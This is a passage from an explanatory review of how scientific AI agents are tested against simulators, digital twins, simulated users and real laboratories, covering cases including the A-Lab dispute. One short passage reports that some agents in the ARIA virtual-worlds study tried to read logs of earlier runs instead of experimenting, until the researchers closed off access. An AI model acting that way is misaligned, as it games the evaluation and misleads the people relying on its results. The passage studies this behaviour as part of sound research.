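One test used 21 pairs of natural enzymes, each made up of a working enzyme and its *zymogen*, an inactive precursor that the body switches on when needed. The best metric reached an AUROC of only 0.61. To estimate what chance alone would produce, Zhang and colleagues randomly swapped the labels "active" and "inactive" within the pairs 5,000 times, each time recording the best score among the 39 metrics they had analysed. These best scores had a median of 0.63, and 5% of them exceeded 0.68. The best score with the real labels was therefore slightly lower than the best score typically obtained with random labels.

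A zymogen already contains the catalytic amino acids, and in a larger set of 49 pairs their arrangement typically differed by only about 0.2 Å between the zymogen and the active enzyme. The metric fails because it is based only on this arrangement, so its input is almost the same for a working enzyme as for an inactive one, much as the bracket simulation's input was for the two aluminium plates.

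The results were better on 192 designed enzymes that use zinc to split molecules. Sixteen were active when tested. The best metric estimates how tightly the atoms within each catalytic amino acid crowd one another, and active designs tended to have less crowding. Its AUROC was 0.80, and chance alone would produce a value above 0.73 only 5% of the time. If the laboratory had filled a 96-well plate only from the least crowded quarter of the designs, it could have expected 22 active enzymes instead of 8.

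That may overstate what the metric can do. Ten of the 16 active designs came from two groups of similar backbones, so the result may reflect a few good backbones. The other 176 designs had no reported activity, but nobody confirmed that they were inactive, and 21 of them never produced soluble protein. In another test, Zhang and colleagues damaged catalytic amino acids in computer models of natural enzymes and made the same changes elsewhere in the protein. The crowding metric responded more strongly to the catalytic changes than to the others only 52% of the time, so it may detect strained designs in general rather than anything specific to catalysis.

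### What earlier filtering hides

All 192 designs had passed their campaign's own filters, which makes the AUROC hard to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are active, and that 90 of the active ones and 300 of the 900 inactive ones have good geometry at the active site. Geometry has an AUROC of 0.78 across all the candidates. If the designers test only the candidates with good geometry, the share of active designs rises from 10% to 23%. But the tested designs all have the same value for geometry, so its AUROC among them is 0.5, and a researcher who sees only those designs would wrongly conclude that geometry is useless.

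The AUROC of 0.80 therefore suggests that crowding adds information that the earlier filters missed. It doesn't show that crowding is a better metric than the ones those filters used, or that it would reach 0.80 among unfiltered candidates. The 0.80 also isn't directly comparable with the 0.61 for natural enzymes, because a metric has to detect different things in the two tests. Many designs fail because they don't fold properly, while a zymogen is a well-folded protein that is switched off.

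Earlier filtering may also affect the meta-analysis of binders. If some of the original designers chose their candidates by ipAE, the tested designs would differ little in ipAE, and ipSAE's advantage over it would look larger than it is.

Hit rates don't isolate a filter's effect either. Zhang and colleagues cite a campaign in which 18% of 190 designed enzymes worked after three rounds of filtering with AlphaFold 3, compared with 1 to 2% in earlier campaigns. They point out that the increase also reflects every other change in method between campaigns. To measure the filter's effect alone, researchers would also have to test designs it rejected from the same batch.

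### Function and unfamiliar proteins

A good score reduces the number of assays needed when a designer wants only a few binders and the target resembles those on which the score has worked. But a protein that binds its target may still not be useful. For example, a design could attach to VEGF-A without stopping it from stimulating blood vessel growth. Nobody tested whether the binders in the Claude campaign block or activate anything, or determined the structure of any of them attached to its target.

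Cancer researchers measure this kind of function by building binders into receptors on immune cells and checking whether the cells respond to the target. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* found that ipSAE was the best-calibrated score for choosing such binders. But designs from one program contained too much alanine, a small amino acid. The researchers suspect that this left the contact surfaces poorly packed and weakened binding, even in designs that met the usual score cutoffs. Cells must also be able to produce the binder. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* found that some sequence features missed by structural scores are linked to successful production and binding.

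Predictors are also less reliable on complexes unlike those they learned from. In *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes*, AlphaFold 3 was considerably less accurate when a complex had no structural relatives in the model's training data, although it predicted some familiar complexes incorrectly and some unfamiliar ones correctly. The failures in the Claude campaign likewise included both BBF-14, which has no evolutionary history, and MBP, a natural protein for which designed binders already existed.

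An agent can also succeed on a target with no known de novo binders. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent research one such target, GM2A, and describe candidate binders in words for a design program to build. An earlier campaign had found no binder for GM2A, but 9 of the 89 designs in this one bound to it.

A low score can also be misleading. When Shanehsazzadeh rescored the designs for SpCas9 and latent GDF-8, many scored near zero because the predictors could not reproduce the target's structure. Some designs for these targets still bound, including one that bound SpCas9 with a *K*_D of a few nanomolar.

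An agent can also use laboratory results as data for its next designs. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind a target, in three rounds, each with laboratory tests. For the blood-clotting protein thrombin, the hit rate among new designs rose from 0% to 26% and then 42%. For myoglobin, a muscle protein, it fell from 10% to 4% before reaching 34%. Random sequences never bound. The myoglobin drop shows that laboratory results from one round don't guarantee better designs in the next.

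## Simulated laboratories and simulated people: agents where no good simulator exists

Structure predictors can score a new protein because laboratories have already determined the structures of many others. Most laboratory questions have no comparable program. No equations explain why a piece of coral yields too little RNA, or predict how an impatient customer will describe a missing parcel.

When no good simulator exists, an agent can look for a record of the same experiment. It can also use a model fitted to such records, which covers conditions close to the recorded ones. If neither exists, it can prompt a language model to simulate the laboratory or the customer. The language model will answer almost any request, even when it has no basis for the answer.

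### A twin built from laboratory records

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) builds simulated laboratories from records and fitted models, and compares them with a language model simulating the same laboratories. It has 52 tasks, 49 of which each come directly from one laboratory's records, such as an open notebook, raw instrument files or the data behind a paper. Each task has a cutoff point. The tested agent receives the notebooks, data and interim conclusions from before the cutoff, and usually has to decide which of the laboratory's conclusions hold. The laboratory's later findings are the hidden answer. Most tasks let the agent run new experiments up to a limit, counted in units such as laboratory days.

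The agent describes each experiment in ordinary language, and a second agent, the twin, returns the result. The twin first searches the laboratory's records. If the laboratory measured that condition on comparable material, the twin returns the recorded value. Otherwise it runs a calculator, a fixed program that Wan and Zhu wrote from the laboratory's data, for instance by fitting a physical formula to its measurements. The calculators extend the records only to nearby settings, and each extension has a written justification. If neither the records nor the literature constrains a quantity, the twin marks the request as a simulation limit, charges nothing for it and states that the reply is not an experimental result.

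To compare the twin with its alternatives, Wan and Zhu replayed the experiments in the expert route, a sequence that solves the task, for 12 of the tasks. The record contained the true reading for 63 of the requested experiments. Each environment answered every request in two separate sessions, and the same language model, DeepSeek-flash, ran all the environments.

| Environment | Readings that deviated from the record | Requests with inconsistent answers | Sessions in which the expert's report passed |
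| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model with the task description | 41% | 31% | 17 of 24 |
| Language model with the raw files | 14% | 8% | 21 of 24 |
| Twin | 2% | 4% | 23 of 24 |

A language model's general knowledge is a poor basis for simulating one laboratory's numbers. In a pilot, a model made up a metabolic curve about 20 times slower than the recorded one. Giving the model the raw files helped a great deal, but it could still copy the wrong numbers. In the last column, the expert's report passed in 17 of 24 sessions even when two in five readings were wrong, so a correct final report is weak evidence that the readings behind it were correct.

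These error rates cover only conditions that the laboratory had measured. To test the calculators on other conditions, Wan and Zhu hid some of the measurements in three tasks and had a separate session rebuild the calculators without them. The median error was 0.74% for conditions between the remaining measurements and 2.47% for conditions outside their range. These errors are small, but for a third of the 15 hidden readings, the calculators were off by more than twice the laboratory's own repeatability.

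In some tasks, the answer depends on a number nobody has measured. One concerns a radiocarbon laboratory whose dates for ancient bones came out too old. One agent changed its recommendation for small samples when Wan and Zhu replaced the assumed amount of residue left after ultrasonic cleaning with an equally plausible amount. The correct conclusion also depends on that amount, so only measuring the residue could settle it.

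The twin also has access to the hidden answer, because its readings must agree with causes that the laboratory discovered only later. A twin this faithful is therefore possible only after a laboratory has solved the problem. Researchers can use it to test how well agents design experiments, but no such twin exists for an open question.

### When the reading is invented

One of the tasks comes from a 2010 project on airway muscle cells, some of which had been exposed to cigarette smoke extract. The researcher broke the cells open in a liquid called RIPA buffer and measured the protein in six of the resulting cell extracts. The readings turned out to come from the detergent in the buffer, not the cells. RIPA contains a lot of detergent. The recipe in the University of St Andrews' *Preparation of protein lysates from adherent cells using RIPA buffer* (2014) lists three kinds, at 1%, 0.5% and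 0.1%.

A simple test is to measure the buffer without cells. If the reading stays high, the buffer is the cause. But a language model simulating this laboratory without its records has no source for that reading. It could easily return a value near zero, because blank samples normally read near zero, and the agent would then rule out the true cause.

By the data-processing inequality, a reading that the model makes up adds no information about this laboratory beyond what the model already had, whereas a real reading can add a great deal. The two can look identical, so an agent that receives a plausible invented reading treats its question as settled. An error message or a notice of a simulation limit would instead show the agent that the question is still open.

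Even a fairly low error rate matters over a whole investigation. If errors were independent, an agent that made ten requests to the language model with the raw files would get at least one wrong reading 78% of the time, and nothing would show which readings were wrong.

Agents can't rely on noticing that a reading looks wrong, either. Wan and Zhu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to look for flaws in four of the twins. Of the 39 it claimed, 13 were real, 15 were false alarms, and 11 were acceptable limits of the simulation. In a task that used public data, every reading it called physically implausible was a real measurement.

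### What agents did in the simulated laboratories

Wan and Zhu tested 13 models. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average of 45.0 out of 100, followed by Opus 5.5 with 40.2. The others scored 31.7 or less. A report that misses any core finding scores zero, so 45.0 doesn't mean the agent got nearly half of each task right. The expert routes averaged 97.8.

The agents could not pass by relying on prior knowledge alone. Wan and Zhu set the budget to zero for 33 tasks whose starting files lacked the decisive data, and neither Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash passed any of them. DeepSeek-flash passed six of the same tasks with its normal budget. In another test, Wan and Zhu changed the hidden cause of a laboratory's problem but kept the starting files identical. The agent's conclusion changed to match the new cause in 8 of the 10 cases that could be judged.

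Larger budgets rarely helped. Of 21 failed runs by Opus 5.5 on tasks that charged for experiments, only eight had used at least 90% of the budget, and doubling the budget turned just two of those into passes. Wan and Zhu also classified the 16 runs in which Opus 5.5 scored zero on tasks that need experiments. In seven, the agent accepted a mechanism without a test that could have ruled it out. In four, it chose a procedure on weak early evidence, and in one it used up a scarce material too soon. The remaining four failed because of how the agent read its results or wrote its report.

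One task shows the most common error. A laboratory's readings of glycogen, a stored sugar, in oyster tissue were about 30% too low because a one-microlitre transfer delivered only about 70% of the sample. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, ruled them out and measured the samples again. When the readings were still low, it blamed the calibration.

Measuring again could not distinguish the two explanations, because the reading would be low again under either one. Diluting the sample tenfold and transferring ten microlitres, which contain the same amount of glycogen, could distinguish them. The reading would stay the same if the calibration is at fault, but rise by about 43% (1/0.7) if the small transfer is at fault and the larger one is accurate. Opus 5.5 never tested the one-microlitre transfer.

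Sometimes the agent ran the right experiment and still drew the wrong conclusion. Opus 5.5 wrote a plan before each run, and in 11 cases it lost marks on a decision that the plan had stated in full. In nine of those, it had carried out the planned experiment. For example, it regrew a patient's cell line twice, got low growth both times and still called the line normal.

### Evidence that agents collect but do not use

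In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in eight kinds of scientific work, from molecular simulation to identifying the metals dissolved in an unknown solution. Most of the experiments were simulated, but one group of tasks used a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by touch. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

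A language model labelled each step in a sample of the recorded runs, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. Only 26% of the runs showed the agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it.

As Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains, the 68% is the share of runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The rate was higher in routine procedures (82%), where an unused result may do little harm, than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). The labels seem sound, since they agreed with human readers 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 runs. The models tested are now old, though, and newer ones may behave differently.

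Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, narrowed down where the reasoning fails. They invented organisms with 20 genes and gave each organism a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block the activity of genes and observe three traits. It then had to name the fault and propose a change that would restore the healthy traits.

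Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. Changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault without correcting it, so the return of healthy traits is only an indirect check on the diagnosis.

The available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms in the full study. The other seven were like the two aluminium plates, because some other fault would have produced the same result in every permitted experiment. When more than one fault fitted the first observation and an experiment could rule out an alternative, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

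Gogleva and colleagues then gave seven models the records of 43 real sessions. When the record included the two competing faults and the predicted result of every experiment under each fault, the models chose correctly 88 to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, they were right 51 to 74% of the time. They could find the decisive result in a long log, but they often failed to work out what results each fault would produce. So telling an agent to write down its predictions before an experiment may not be enough, because the predictions also have to be right.

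A model's prior knowledge can also override the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells, then altered the data files so that the evidence for the answer disappeared or pointed to a different option. The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. In just 41% of runs, they answered correctly with the original data, responded when the evidence disappeared, and followed the evidence when it pointed to a different option.

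In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene that identifies a certain cell type. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still chose it as its answer. That answer is true in ordinary biology, and a scientist might also distrust data that contradict a well-known fact. But most of the runs that kept the old answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, but prior knowledge seems to have stopped them from following it.

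Researchers disagree about whether better instructions can fix this. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the harness accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability, and they conclude that the models need different training. But they compared only two fairly simple harnesses. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that agents did not explicitly revise their beliefs when they only planned their work. Under a protocol that tied every change of belief to a piece of evidence, they did so in both directions on every task. This makes their reasoning easier to audit, but an agent can record a revision and still be wrong.

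Agents sometimes discover rules they could not have remembered. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe an experiment at ARIA, a British research funding agency. They placed agents in five virtual worlds, each with about five invented laws and a few simulated instruments. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship in a world about cause and effect. In the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, neither found more than three of the five. The scoring was generous, because it took the best of three runs and did not penalise false laws. A researcher relying on one of these agents would need to know how many of its stated laws were false.

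Some of the agents also tried to read the logs of earlier runs instead of experimenting, until Rowstron and Chadha closed off access. In a separate task, agents mixed 40 ingredients to find the best material, using noisy measurements. Letting them write their own analysis code, or keep notes on strategy between runs, helped surprisingly little by itself. Some agents put their effort into oversized search programs that ran out of time or memory.

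### Simulated customers

Developers often test customer-service agents on language models that play the customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this practice by having people play the same customers. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. The customers were 451 people and 31 language models, all dealing with the same agent.

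The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were easier to serve, and tended to give their full name, email address and order number at once, while a person might only mention wanting to return something. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and brief in 1%, while people were polite in 15% and brief in 29%. Simulated customers were also less likely to accuse the agent of anything.

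As with robot simulators, the error can go in either direction. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like conversation gave success rates below the human figure, apparently because they were bad at following the customer's instructions. Prompting did not easily close the gap either. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits moved closer to human ones, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

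People also judged success differently from the benchmark, which passes a conversation if the final database matches the expected one. The human customers considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgement can be wrong. A customer can't see the database and may be satisfied with a refund that never went through, while the database check can reject a solution the customer would have accepted.

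The people in this study were paid volunteers playing a part, so they too are a proxy for customers who have lost their own luggage. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people. Robot researchers similarly use a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones.

### Simulated survey respondents

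Language models also answer surveys in place of people. A researcher describes a person, for instance by age, region and politics, and asks the model to answer as that person would. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) lists current uses including opinion estimation, market research and testing draft questionnaires.

Some early results were encouraging. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American respondents and obtained correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human data. In a laptop study by Brand and colleagues, GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for more memory and storage were 64 to 90% of the human figures, so a manufacturer that priced these upgrades by the lower end of that range would undercharge by about a third.

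A simulator can match the public's average answers without producing realistic respondents. Suppose a survey asks two yes-or-no questions, and half the public answers yes to both while the other half answers no to both. If half the simulated respondents answer yes only to the first question and the other half only to the second, the simulator still gets the correct total of 50% yes on each question. But none of its respondents answers like a real person, and a researcher who used them to study how the two opinions are related would find a perfect negative correlation instead of a perfect positive one.

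Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this kind of failure on two American social surveys. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point and calculated the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. All six language models left some real people without a close match. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a crude method that picks each answer separately, based on how often real people gave it, and ignores how answers go together.

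That crude method needs the human totals, and so does any check of a simulated sample. A company that uses simulated respondents to avoid running a survey doesn't have those totals for its new question. It might cite good results on earlier surveys, but *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers must establish validity for each procedure and each use. Engineers apply the same rule when they trust a simulator only under the conditions for which it has been validated.

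Relying on simulated respondents is least risky when real people will answer later. A pilot with people can still expose a confusing question that simulated respondents missed in a draft questionnaire. But a company that publishes simulated answers as public opinion has no later step that would reveal an error. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) warns that output can look like a survey without being valid evidence.

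## Case reports: autonomous laboratories and the reading of instruments

A laboratory can reveal errors that a simulation misses, because its instruments return new data about the real object. But a person or a program still has to interpret that data, which may be a curve, an image or a voltage. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, distinguish the conditions a controller commands, those the apparatus produces and those the instruments record. A change in the signal may come from the specimen, from drift in the apparatus or from the measurement. A physical test can therefore also produce a false pass if software picks the wrong explanation.

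Many laboratory agents check only the commands. AutoLabs, a system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. A language model then checks the instructions against a list covering units, timing and transfers between plates. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the robot could always load the final version's instructions for four of five test experiments, with occasional problems on the fifth, but that it fully carried out only two of the five. An expert who worked with the system improved its results but still missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment.

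### Forty-one reported successes

The best-known dispute over an instrument reading concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The staff made two more by grinding or heating samples again.

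The targets had already passed a computational check for stability. They came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures, and the team cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. Each target lay on or very near the *convex hull*. A compound is on the hull if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy, so the compound should not break down into others.

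The A-Lab was a set of specialised programs and robot arms rather than a single language-model agent. One program, trained on published recipes, suggested up to five ways to make each target. Robots weighed and mixed the ingredients, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program used the results to choose the next recipe. People refilled the powders and dealt with breakdowns, and still do. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes alerts that reach a sleeping graduate student when a rack jams.

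### What an X-ray pattern can show

X-rays reflect strongly from a crystal only at angles where the waves from successive layers of atoms line up. For layers a distance *d* apart and X-rays of wavelength *λ*, this happens when

*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the beam and the layers. The instrument plots intensity against 2*θ*. The positions of the peaks give the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. The grains of a powder point in every direction, so all the reflections fall onto one curve, and two different structures can produce almost the same curve.

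Analysts usually test an identification by *Rietveld refinement*. Software starts from an assumed structure, calculates the curve it would produce, and adjusts quantities such as atomic spacing and grain size to match the measured curve as closely as possible. The result shows how well the assumed structure fits, but it doesn't rule out structures that nobody has tried.

The A-Lab automated this work. A neural network identified the likely compounds in each sample, and a second program refined the fit. Szymanski and colleagues had trained the second program on eight measured patterns, all from the same lithium manganese oxide, and rewarded it for reducing the mismatch. The laboratory had no measured patterns for its targets, so the team simulated them from calculated structures. Those structures were about 4% too large in volume on average, which shifts the peaks. A correction reduced the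 typical error to about 1.8%.

The calculated structures were also all *ordered*, meaning that each position in the crystal holds one particular element. In many real compounds, two elements share positions at random. Databases like the Materials Project leave out this disorder because the calculations can't place half an atom of each element on one position.

The compound Mg₃NiO₄ shows how an X-ray pattern can reveal the difference. In the predicted structure, the metal atoms sit on the corners and face centres of a repeating cube, with nickel on the corners and magnesium on the faces. In the disordered version, both metals share all these positions. For layers one cube edge apart, the strength of the combined wave is proportional to

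*f*(corner) − *f*(face),

where *f* is how strongly the average atom at that position scatters X-rays. Nickel scatters more strongly than magnesium, so the ordered structure produces a peak. If the metals are mixed at random, the average atom is the same everywhere, the difference is zero and the peak disappears. With a cube edge of 4.203 ångströms and the common X-ray wavelength of 1.541 ångströms, the peak should appear at 2*θ* = 21.1°.

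The A-Lab's pattern had no such peak, as Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. The cube's edge is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and varies almost linearly with composition in between. An edge of 4.203 corresponds to about 74% magnesium, close to the 75% in the recipe. So the powder apparently had the intended composition, but it was a disordered mixture that chemists had studied for decades.

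For other targets, X-rays could hardly have shown whether the elements were ordered or mixed. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and a compound in which they are ordered gives nearly the same curve as one in which they are mixed. A better refinement program can't recover a difference that barely appears in the curve, so someone would have to use another kind of measurement.

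### The critique

Leeman and colleagues went through all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new. They looked most closely at the 36 samples in which the target reportedly made up most of the product, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

- In 24 samples, nothing showed that the elements were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known.
- In 18, the calculated curve fitted the measured one very badly, often missing strong peaks.
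- In 8, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- In 3, the compound was already in the main database of measured crystal structures.

The remaining sample was a calcium iron phosphate. Mineralogists described the same compound as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

Their main criticism was that the laboratory looked only for confirmation. A good fit to a new structure is weak evidence until someone has tried to explain the same curve with known compounds, including the ingredients and likely by-products. For example, five of the claimed compounds contained lead and antimony and closely matched disordered compounds that chemists had reported in 1985 and 1986.

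Leeman and colleagues praised the robotics and the choice of recipes. They acknowledged that having to trace the published curves from images weakened their own analysis, and they did not claim that their alternative fits were the best possible.

### The correction

In 2026, Nature published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. They had refitted the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had examined the new analysis. The correction removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been included in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, it confirmed 36 and called 4 inconclusive. The success rate fell from 41 of 58 (71%) to 36 of 57 (63%).

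The correction also withdrew the implication that the "novel" materials were necessarily new to science. The team had meant that they were new to the prediction platform, and the title now refers to "inorganic materials". However, the original article had also made the stronger claim that the team knew of no previous synthesis reports for 52 of the 58 targets. The supplement to the corrected version lists earlier reports of the same or a related compound for 44 of the 57.

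Those earlier reports exist for 38 of the 42 compounds that the laboratory or its staff made or may have made, but for only 6 of the 15 that nobody managed to make. The A-Lab did much better on compounds close to known ones. One likely reason is that it began with recipes for similar materials, and Szymanski and colleagues found that these recipes were more likely to succeed when the similarity was high. A larger calculated margin of stability did not clearly make success more likely.

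Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version of the target, because their database can represent only ordered ones. That standard is reasonable for testing whether robots can make a powder with the intended composition and basic structure, but too generous for testing the prediction, because the calculation also predicted the ordering, which was often the only difference between the target and a known material.

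They still disagree about some of the samples. Szymanski and colleagues say that, for each of the 36 confirmed compounds, a fit is satisfactory only if it includes the target. Leeman and colleagues argued that several samples were mixtures of known compounds. An independent laboratory could remake the disputed powders and examine them with other instruments, which would give stronger evidence than refitting the same curves.

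Even according to its critics, the laboratory produced useful information about the calculations. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ yielded LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists routinely make LaMnO₃, but it is highly unstable according to the calculations. The failed attempts therefore pointed to an error in the database that further calculations by the same method would not have exposed.

### Human chemists and the same predictions

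Disorder is a problem for people too. For *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (November 2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, and fitted both ordered and disordered structures to the X-ray patterns.

| What formed | Targets |
| --- | --- |
| The predicted ordered structure | 6 |
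| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Something unidentified | 4 |

Under a rule like the A-Lab's, roughly 16 of the 34 targets would count as successes. Requiring the predicted order leaves 6, and requiring a compound that is also clearly new leaves 3. Two of the 6 were already in the older literature, but the databases had not marked them as known, and Di Gianluca and colleagues found the earlier reports only in a more thorough search after their experiments.

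These results compare computed predictions of stability with attempts to make the compounds. The reliability of such predictions varies widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 predicted sulphides and selenides. A second computed check could help, using an existing model that estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone. Six of the 17 targets with an estimate of 20% or less formed the predicted structure, and none of the 17 with higher estimates did.

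### What a search of DNA databases can establish

Agents can also report a biological finding without an instrument, by searching databases of DNA sequences. For example, an agent might find a group of unfamiliar genes that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes.

The databases contain sequences that laboratories have read from real organisms, so a search of this kind can show that certain genes exist, that they sit next to each other in many species and that the proteins they encode resemble known enzymes. Genes that stay together in distantly related species often work together, so the pattern is evidence of a shared function.

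But related enzymes can do different jobs. The sequence alone isn't enough to tell whether these proteins cut DNA, what activates them, or whether they would work in another kind of cell. Someone has to produce and test them, as with the designed proteins whose scores only partly predicted their behaviour.

### A loop that rejected its own result

In a more encouraging case from a laboratory in Japan, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of an experiment on diamond, described in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*. The diamond contains many defects in which a nitrogen atom sits beside an empty position. Microwave pulses can turn each defect's spin, a quantum property that affects how brightly the diamond glows. The detector measures the average over many defects, each responding slightly differently to the same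 pulse.

Some of the language models proposed research questions, one acted as principal investigator, and others did calculations, operated the instrument, coordinated the work or reviewed the manuscript. In about 30 hours, the principal investigator rejected 75 proposals as already known, illogical, unimportant or impossible to test. It then accepted a reworked version of an idea it had rejected earlier.

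The question was how many calibration measurements it takes to predict the diamond's response to every sequence of up to *L* pulses when each pulse's phase can vary. The principal investigator proved that the minimum is *L*² + 1, provided that each defect's errors stay constant during a sequence. For three pulses, the minimum is 10, while the original proposal had guaranteed only that 91 would be enough. Another agent confirmed the formula by computer for five and six pulses. Neither the proof nor the computer check showed whether the errors stay constant in a real diamond.

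The first experimental design used nine three-pulse sequences and five shorter ones to predict four further readings. The principal investigator rejected it because ordinary interpolation between the nine would have predicted the same four readings, so a match would not have been evidence for the new rule. The coordinating agent suggested a redesign, which used only five three-pulse sequences and the five shorter ones. For one combination of the four readings, the rule now predicted a clear signal, while interpolation predicted zero.

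The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria, which the principal investigator had set in advance, so an agent that checked only whether its predictions came true would have reported success. But the run failed two controls comparing readings that should have been the same. The signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning, then jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone in the laboratory switched on the lights. The principal investigator ruled the run inconclusive.

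The agents kept the criteria but changed the measurement procedure. A first short trial failed the controls again, and a second passed. They then ran the experiment for six hours with the sequences in random order, and it passed every test. The decisive combination was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a count per shot, compared with the rule's prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3.

People built the apparatus, designed the agent system and set the operating limits that a safety agent enforced. The agents that proposed questions received a description of the equipment and a fairly specific brief. Mansouri and colleagues report that the agents handled the investigation itself, from choosing the question to judging the result.

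The case covers one apparatus, and the experiment tested the rule only for sequences of up to three pulses. Mansouri and colleagues did not run a version without the critical principal investigator, so it is unknown how much that role contributed. Still, the procedure compared the favoured explanation with rivals and included controls that could show that a good match was wrong, both of which Leeman and colleagues found missing in the A-Lab.

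### From cases to counts

Case reports can show how a failure happens. The missing peak at 21.1° explains how a powder with the right composition can still be the wrong material, and the room lights explain how a reading can drift while the predictions keep matching. But case reports can't show how often such failures happen, because researchers tend to write about the striking ones. Similarly, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a single completed run shows that a system can do something but gives little evidence of how reliably it does it.

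A count would require independently checking many results, and outsiders often lack the material to do that checking. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what the developers of 24 research systems had published. Code was available for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces needed to reproduce a particular run. Only 38% reported any method for checking whether a result was new.

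Nine of the systems worked in a closed loop, using each result to decide what to do next. In seven of them, the check was a mechanical rerun. Another system's developers claimed a stronger check, but nobody outside the team had confirmed it. The only system with an externally validated check predated language-model agents, so no system based on language models had demonstrated one.

The survey mainly covers computational research on AI, where outsiders can inspect code and results, and includes only five systems from neighbouring fields, so its figures may not hold for physical laboratories. The people who classified the systems agreed less often about autonomy and novelty checks than about what developers had released, which makes the finding about closed loops less certain than the figure for code.

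Missing records make an error much harder to find, though they don't mean that a result is wrong. Leeman and colleagues could dispute the A-Lab's readings in detail because its team had published the diffraction curves and the structures fitted to them.

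## Engineering practice: when a simulation may stand in for a test

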